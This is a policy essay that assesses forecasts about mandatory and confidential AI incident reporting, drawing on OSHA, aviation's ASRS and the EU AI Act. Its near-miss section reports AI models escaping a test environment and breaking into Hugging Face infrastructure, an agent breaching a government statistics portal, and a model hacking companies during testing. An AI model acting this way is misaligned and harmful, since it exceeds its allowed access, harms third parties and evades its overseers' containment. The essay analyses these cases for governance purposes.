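Cheng and McKernon forecast that the United States, the European Union and China would all have mandatory reporting of "severe" AI incidents in the next two to three years. That window runs from March 2026 to March 2027 if counted from the post, and from May 2026 to May 2027 if counted from the chapter. They expected severe incidents to typically involve significant financial loss, injury or death, or disruption of critical infrastructure. In many cases, the reporting duties would be part of rules on subjects such as cybersecurity or healthcare. Governments would enforce them through reviews and substantial fines, as does the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), the US federal workplace safety agency.

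The American score depends on whether state law counts, so the table gives both versions as of early December 2026.

| Forecast | EU | China | US, federal law only | US, with state law |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reporting is mandatory | Yes | Yes, if the incident harms a network, system or data | Only for vehicle crashes and under rules not written for AI | Yes, for frontier developers |
| It covers severe harm | Yes | Infrastructure and financial loss, but not most injuries | Crashes, injuries linked to medical devices, data leaks and losses that matter to investors | Mostly at catastrophic scale |
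| It sits in rules not written for AI | Mostly no | Yes | Yes, apart from the crash order | No |
| Reviews and substantial fines back it up | Yes, on paper | Partly, through older laws | Yes, for vehicles | Partly |

The main forecast has come true for the European Union, but for China only for AI failures that are also cybersecurity incidents. Neither forecast was difficult to make, because the European Parliament adopted the AI Act two days after the post and the Chinese draft was already public.

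The American part of the forecast was the real prediction. Cheng and McKernon wrote about "leading governments" and their "internal agencies", which most naturally means the federal government. On that reading, the United States has no general duty to report severe AI incidents and only a few months left to create one. If state law counts, the forecast came true in January 2026. They seem to deserve partial credit. SB 53 binds the leading American developers, the companies the forecast was about, but Cheng and McKernon expected an American duty because of the two provisions of the executive order. Those provisions never required anyone to report, and they were gone within a year. The duty came instead from the state legislatures, which the review did not cover.

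The forecast is also too easy to satisfy. If a cybersecurity rule that happens to cover some AI incidents is enough, then the federal rule on disclosure to investors, in force since December 2023, had already fulfilled the American part before the post appeared, as had the crash order and the rules on medical devices. The prediction that American duties would come from rules not written for AI is more interesting because it could turn out to be false. It was wrong about the main new duties, which come from laws that California, New York and Illinois wrote specifically for frontier AI.

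### OSHA as a model of enforcement

OSHA requires most employers with more than ten workers to keep a log of work-related injuries and illnesses, though some low-risk industries are exempt. Every employer that OSHA covers must also report a work-related death within eight hours, and an amputation, the loss of an eye or a hospital admission within 24 hours. OSHA then decides whether to inspect the workplace or ask the employer to investigate. It also carries out many inspections that no report prompted, so the review is too narrow in describing OSHA's main daily work as following up incident reports.

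If inspectors find a violation, OSHA can fine the employer, who may contest the fine before an independent commission. Cheng and McKernon call the fines "hefty". In 2025 the maximum was $16,550 for a serious violation and $165,514 for a wilful or repeated one. That is not much for a large company, though inspectors can cite several violations at once.

The American state laws differ from this model. OSHA can fine an employer for the unsafe machine as well as for hiding the accident. California's SB 53 allows fines against a large developer for failing to report, making false statements or breaking its own published safety framework, but it sets no general safety standard. The Office of Emergency Services must review the reports it receives, but the Act gives it no power to inspect the company. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* treats the enforcement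 of reporting and the actions that follow a report as separate design choices. California enforces reporting but mostly leaves the actions that follow a report to the developer. Its fines are larger than OSHA's, but $1 million is at most 0.2% of annual revenue for any company large enough to face that fine, compared with the EU's maximum of 3%.

The chapter, unlike the post, gives a figure for the OSHA model's effect, a "modest four percent" fall in worker injuries. Cheng and McKernon attribute the figure to "independent reports" but link to only one policy brief, from the Mercatus Center, a research centre at George Mason University that generally favours lighter regulation.

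Stronger evidence comes from *Randomized Government Safety Inspections Reduce Worker Injuries with No Detectable Job Loss*, by David Levine, Michael Toffel and Matthew Johnson (*Science*, 2012). The paper compares 409 workplaces in high-risk industries that California's workplace safety agency chose at random to inspect with 409 similar ones that it could have chosen but did not. Injury rates fell by 9.4% more at the inspected workplaces, and the cost of injuries by 26% more, with no detectable effect on jobs or sales. Because the selection was random, it is hard to attribute the difference to safer firms being inspected more.

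Both figures can be right, because 4% is an estimate of OSHA's effect across the whole economy, where most workplaces are rarely inspected, and 9.4% is the effect of an inspection on the inspected workplace. The second figure is more useful for designing AI rules, because there are few frontier developers and a regulator could realistically inspect them all.

However, neither figure is evidence that reporting duties prevent injuries. The California study used random inspections so that accidents and complaints would not trigger them. In 2015, the first year of OSHA's current rules on severe injuries, employers sent in 10,388 reports, but the agency estimated that perhaps half or more of such injuries went unreported.

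Publicity may matter more than the reports or the fines. In *Regulation by Shaming*, Johnson (2020) found that one OSHA press release about a workplace's violations improved compliance at nearby workplaces as much as 210 additional inspections would have. The three state AI laws allow little such publicity, because they exempt individual incident reports from public records requests and provide only for anonymised annual summaries.

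## Confidential reports, near misses and international coordination

Cheng and McKernon call legal reporting duties "only the minimum base layer" of an effective network. They write that AI lacked the confidential reporting, near-miss reporting and international coordination that other industries had built.

Experience in other industries mostly supports layering voluntary reporting on top of mandatory reporting. In *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI*, Kevin Wei and Lennart Heim compared nine American industries, including aviation, nuclear power, rail and healthcare. They found that mandatory duties generally cover severe harm, which is rare, and that voluntary channels can bring in the rest. But mandatory reports can still make up most of the total. By one estimate they cite, manufacturers with a legal duty to report submit 90% of the reports in the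 main US database on the safety of drugs and medical devices.

### How the Aviation Safety Reporting System works

On 1 December 1974, TWA Flight 514 descended too early while approaching Dulles airport near Washington and hit a mountain, killing everyone on board. The crew had misunderstood an instruction from air traffic control. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had made a similar mistake in the same place and narrowly survived. They reported it to United, which warned its own pilots, but there was no way to warn pilots at other airlines. According to NASA's *The Case for Confidential Incident Reporting Systems*, the idea of a national reporting system came from these events.

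The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) started a voluntary reporting programme in 1975. Since it also fines pilots and suspends their licences, it realised that few would trust it with their mistakes, so it asked the space agency NASA, which has no power over pilots or airlines, to receive the reports instead. The Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS) opened in April 1976, funded by the FAA and run by NASA.

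Anyone can report a safety problem, though most forms are for people who work in aviation, such as pilots, air traffic controllers, flight attendants and mechanics. According to the FAA's *Aviation Safety Reporting Program* (2021), NASA first checks whether a report describes a crime or an accident. It passes those reports to the authorities with the names still on them and removes the names from all others. The reporter's identity is on a strip attached to the form. NASA stamps the strip with the date and sends it back without keeping a copy.

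The strip also serves as a receipt, which the reporter may need later. Suppose a pilot strays into closed airspace by mistake and a controller notices. The FAA can use the controller's evidence to find that the pilot broke the rules. But it will not fine the pilot or suspend the licence if

- the violation was inadvertent
- it involved no crime, no accident and no sign that the pilot is unqualified
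- the FAA has not found the pilot in violation in the previous five years
- the pilot can prove that a report went to NASA within ten days of the violation, or of the date when the pilot knew or should have known about it

NASA sends alerts about urgent hazards but leaves the remedy to the FAA, the airlines and the airports. By about 2002, it had received more than 558,000 reports and issued about 4,000 alerts. It also mailed a monthly bulletin of lessons to more than 80,000 pilots, controllers and others. By 2023, it had received more than two million reports.

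### The argument from aviation to AI

Cheng and McKernon do not set out a formal argument for an AI version of this system, but their case seems to rest on three premises:

1. The ASRS sharply reduced deaths in American aviation.
2. It did so because it is confidential, voluntary and non-punitive.
3. AI work is similar enough to aviation for the same design to succeed.

If all three are true, AI needs a similar body.

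The evidence that the system reduces deaths is weak. Cheng and McKernon write that people have noted its effectiveness at "drastically reducing the fatality rate", and link to NASA's paper. That paper contains no fatality figures, and NASA warns in it that voluntary reports are not a representative sample of what happens in the air. The FAA says that most of the reports are not investigated and many similar events go unreported, so the data are generally unsuitable for measuring trends.

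American flying became much safer after 1976, but the reporting system was not the only change. After the TWA crash, for example, the FAA required large airliners to carry a device that warns pilots when they are too close to the ground. The chapter, unlike the post, mentions that the duty to report accidents to the FAA remained in force alongside the ASRS. Neither version separates the effects of these measures. The evidence better supports a weaker claim, that the system reveals hazards nobody would otherwise have reported. That may be reason enough to copy the system, but it doesn't justify promising a drastic fall in deaths.

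Confidentiality matters to the people who report. In a survey of healthcare providers that Wei and Heim cite, 72% of physicians said they would be more likely to report incidents if the reports could not be used in lawsuits. But confidentiality is not enough. The Federal Railroad Administration set up a similar confidential system, also run by NASA, and only 23 of about 800 American railway companies took part. Some of those later withdrew because they thought it was ineffective. NASA credits much of the aviation system's success to an advisory committee from across the industry, whose members helped design the system and then promoted it to their unions.

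The comparison with AI is the weakest premise. It has some credible support: *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), by experts whom California's governor convened, uses the ASRS as its example of confidential reporting. Wei and Heim are more doubtful. AI developers compete hard and have been reluctant to share technical details, and their products can cause harm in almost any industry. The FAA runs some of its other voluntary programmes with labour unions, which hardly exist in AI. It also works closely with airlines, and a similar relationship with AI companies could leave the regulator serving the companies' interests.

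The immunity would also be hard to copy. It works in aviation because the FAA can take away a pilot's licence, so it can promise not to. AI engineers have no such licence and are more likely to fear dismissal or a lawsuit, which a regulator's promise to waive penalties doesn't prevent. Anonymity is harder to guarantee too, because a report about an unreleased model might point to one company and perhaps one team, whereas a report about a confusing approach to Dulles could come from hundreds of crews.

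Unlike a pilot, who can often explain what went wrong, the nurse in the hospital example cannot explain the software. Isabel Richards, Claire Benn and Miri Zilka (2025), in *From Incidents to Insights*, studied 962 entries in the AI Incident Database. They accept that the database falls short for learning about technical failures because it depends on the media. They also found that having an identifiable responsible party did not necessarily lead to more accountability. Confidential reports from developers' staff would help people learn about technical failures, since insiders know more than journalists, but would do little for accountability, because a system like NASA's gives up punishment in exchange for information.

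The argument therefore supports a confidential channel, but not quite the single organisation that Cheng and McKernon want, which would collect reports, run independent safety evaluations and publish advice on best practice. In aviation, by contrast, NASA collects confidential reports, the National Transportation Safety Board investigates accidents, and the FAA makes and enforces the rules. *Beyond Training* (2026), a paper on governing AI systems in use, treats the separation of operators, investigators and regulators as essential, because otherwise operators tend to suppress reports or regulators tend to politicise them. An organisation that took an engineer's confidential report and also publicly graded the employer's models would struggle to keep the trust of both the engineer and the employer.

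No body like the ASRS seems to exist for AI as of December 2026. The EU's AI Office opened a whistleblower channel in November 2025, but the AI Office is the regulator, and the channel is for reporting breaches of the law rather than one's own mistakes. In September 2026 Zaheed Kara of the research centre GovAI was still recommending, in *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, that governments pilot "safe harbor" arrangements to protect developers who report early and candidly.

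### The case for near misses, and the costs

The United crew's report contained the warning that TWA's pilots needed, and it came from an incident in which nobody died. Near misses are also far more common than accidents. In one hospital study that Wei and Heim cite, 82% of reported safety incidents caused no harm and fewer than 1% caused major harm. Another estimate is that there are up to 300 near misses for every harmful event. Near misses may be the only evidence available in time to prevent a catastrophe.

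The number of AI near misses is also a problem. A pharmacist who stops a wrong dose knows that something nearly went wrong, but a popular chatbot might give thousands of mistaken medical answers in a day, most of which nobody acts on. A rule that counted each one as a near miss would send the regulator more reports than it could handle.

A narrower rule needs a clear threshold, because companies exploit vague ones. When American rules were unclear about which defect documents carmakers had to hand over, some manufacturers denied that a fault was a defect or that it affected safety, and one later recalled vehicles for the same fault. Similarly, some state laws exempted breaches of encrypted data, and companies did not report them even when the thieves had also taken the key. Consumer complaints about data breaches fell by 13.1% in states that closed this loophole.

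A near-miss report also proves that a company knew about a danger, which could be costly in court if somebody is hurt later. Firms that fear this may keep fewer records, and a duty to report would then leave everyone knowing less about the dangers.

Wei and Heim find a consensus that people who report their own near misses should not face punishment. Reporting can still be mandatory. *Beyond Predictable Paths* (2026), a paper on incident reporting for AI agents, cites the EU's aviation rules, which require some reports but protect the people who make them and remove identifying details. The paper suggests a similar approach for the AI Act's reporting duty for high-risk systems.

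### The OpenAI and Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, OpenAI models left their test environment and broke into part of Hugging Face's infrastructure. Hugging Face disclosed the breach on 16 July, and OpenAI said five days later that its models were responsible. Nobody was hurt and the financial damage was limited. The incident was a near miss if the concern is what a more capable model might do in the same position, but it was not purely one, because it did harm Hugging Face.

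California officials said the incident did not meet the state's threshold for mandatory reporting. In *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, an article for the legal site Lawfare, Arnold and Llerena (2026) explain why the state laws arguably do not apply. Three of the four kinds of critical safety incident require harm that this one did not cause. The fourth requires deception, and it was unclear whether OpenAI's models had deceived anyone or had simply used every available means to finish a task. Arnold and Llerena object that a regulator often cannot answer such questions without the information a report is supposed to provide. I think this is the most damaging criticism of the state laws.

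OpenAI notified the EU's AI Office of the incident. Bastians and Herbosch think it was reportable under the AI Act, but Fischer and Presta (2026), in *AI Goes Off Script*, think this is unclear. One reason for doubt is that the Act exempts research, testing and development of models that are not yet on the market. The exemption does not cover real-world testing, but according to the regulatory news service MLex (2026), it is uncertain how the exemption applies when a model escapes from a test meant to be contained.

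Fischer and Presta write that the AI Office judged OpenAI's disclosure insufficient and opened an investigation. They may mean preliminary questioning, because Reuters, citing Bloomberg, reported on 4 December that the European Commission was planning to open formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic as early as that month.

Even when a company reports an incident, other developers may learn little from it. GovAI points out that EU rules do not require an independent investigation or require developers to routinely share lessons across the industry. OpenAI allowed METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, to investigate the Hugging Face incident, but voluntary investigations of this kind had a limited scope and left important questions open. LaRoche (2026), in *The Forensic Gap in AI Safety Laws*, finds that the American state laws do not specify what investigation must follow a report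 or what evidence a developer must keep. The EU system covers near misses only to a small extent. A company that reports a serious incident involving a general-purpose model must include any patterns it has noticed that are probably connected to the incident, and act legal lists data on near misses as an example. If no serious incident follows, the company can keep the near misses private.

GovAI recommends that governments make near-miss reporting mandatory, cover incidents during training, testing and internal use, and require independent investigations of the most serious events. Arnold and Llerena would also require reports before anyone is hurt, particularly when someone steals a model or a developer loses control of one. To limit the burden, they would accept a short notice first and a fuller report later, and let regulators revise the list of reportable events as they learn which ones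 matter. This is a reasonable way to handle the volume of reports from frontier developers, because there are so few of them, but it would not work if every hospital with a chatbot had to report.

Thallam (2026), in *With Mythos, a Fable as Old as Time*, argues that the year's incidents happened because the test environments were faulty, not because the models outsmarted anyone, and that years-old cybersecurity standards would have prevented them. If so, the incidents are less alarming as evidence about the models, but the case for sharing near misses is stronger, because one developer can easily warn another about a faulty test environment.

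Developers have not always been quick to give such warnings on their own. Fischer and Presta write that OpenAI waited a month to tell the Australian government that one of its agents had breached a Medicare statistics portal, and then emailed a general public inbox. OpenAI later apologised. Google waited nearly two months to disclose that its Gemini model had hacked three companies during an outside laboratory's test, and did so only when *The Wall Street Journal* asked.

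Cheng and McKernon were right that the lack of near-miss reporting would matter. But their definitions would probably not have covered the Hugging Face incident, because it began in one of OpenAI's own tests.

### International coordination

Cheng and McKernon again look to older industries for examples of international coordination. One is the International Confidential Aviation Safety Systems group, which brings together countries with programmes like the ASRS. According to *Cross-Industry Applications of a Confidential Reporting Model*, the group dates from 1988 and meets every year to compare safety information. It also helps other countries design their own systems.

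Their other example is the International Atomic Energy Agency, which runs separate reporting systems for nuclear power plants, fuel facilities and research reactors. A country generally needs a national system before it can join the agency's main one. National authorities filter the reports and pass on those with lessons for other countries. Cheng and McKernon likewise expected international bodies for AI to enter the discussion within two or three years, after governments had set up national ones.

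McKernon and Cheng were wrong to write that there were no "legitimate international coordination proposals" for AI incident reporting. On 30 October 2023, more than four months before their post, the G7 countries published a code of conduct for developers of advanced AI. One of its eleven actions is for developers to work towards sharing information and reporting incidents, among themselves and with governments, civil society and academics. The United Nations' advisory group on AI also called for a global incident reporting system in 2023, as Wei and Heim note.

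The OECD, a group of mostly wealthy countries, had an expert group on AI incidents by then. In 2023 it launched a monitor that searches news worldwide for such incidents. Dixon and Frase included the monitor among five existing databases in their March 2024 report for CSET.

Even if "legitimate" was meant to exclude schemes without legal force or an organisation behind them, the UN group's call was plainly a proposal, and it came from a body with as good a claim to legitimacy as any. That reading might exclude the G7 code, which is voluntary and created no office to receive reports, and the OECD's monitor, which collects news stories, not reports from governments.

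Since then, there has been more progress on a common reporting format than on a common institution. In February 2025 the OECD published a reporting framework with 29 criteria for describing an incident. If an American and a French regulator record the type of harm and the system involved the same way, they can compare cases even if neither sends the other anything. In its draft guidance on serious incidents, the European Commission aims to align its reporting with this framework wherever possible. So in Europe an international standard is already shaping national systems, the reverse of the order Cheng and McKernon expected.

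China's foreign ministry expressed support in 2025 for sharing information about AI threats and for emergency response at the global level, though Wei and Heim are unsure how this would work in practice. Uuk reported that by November 2026 Brussels was also interested in a global agreement on AI. In *We need to draw a line in the sand* (November 2026), the UK Prime Minister's Office announced that Britain would use its 2027 G20 presidency to seek a "Manchester Compact" that would cover the disclosure of risks and incidents, along with human oversight, independent checks and beneficial use. Other governments have yet to agree to it.

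Article 78(5) of the AI Act offers a more immediate option. Arnold and Llerena point out that it allows the Commission and EU member states to exchange confidential information with authorities in other countries with which they have confidentiality agreements. This could matter to the United States, because the AI Office received a notification about the Hugging Face incident, which California's law apparently did not require OpenAI to report to its home state.
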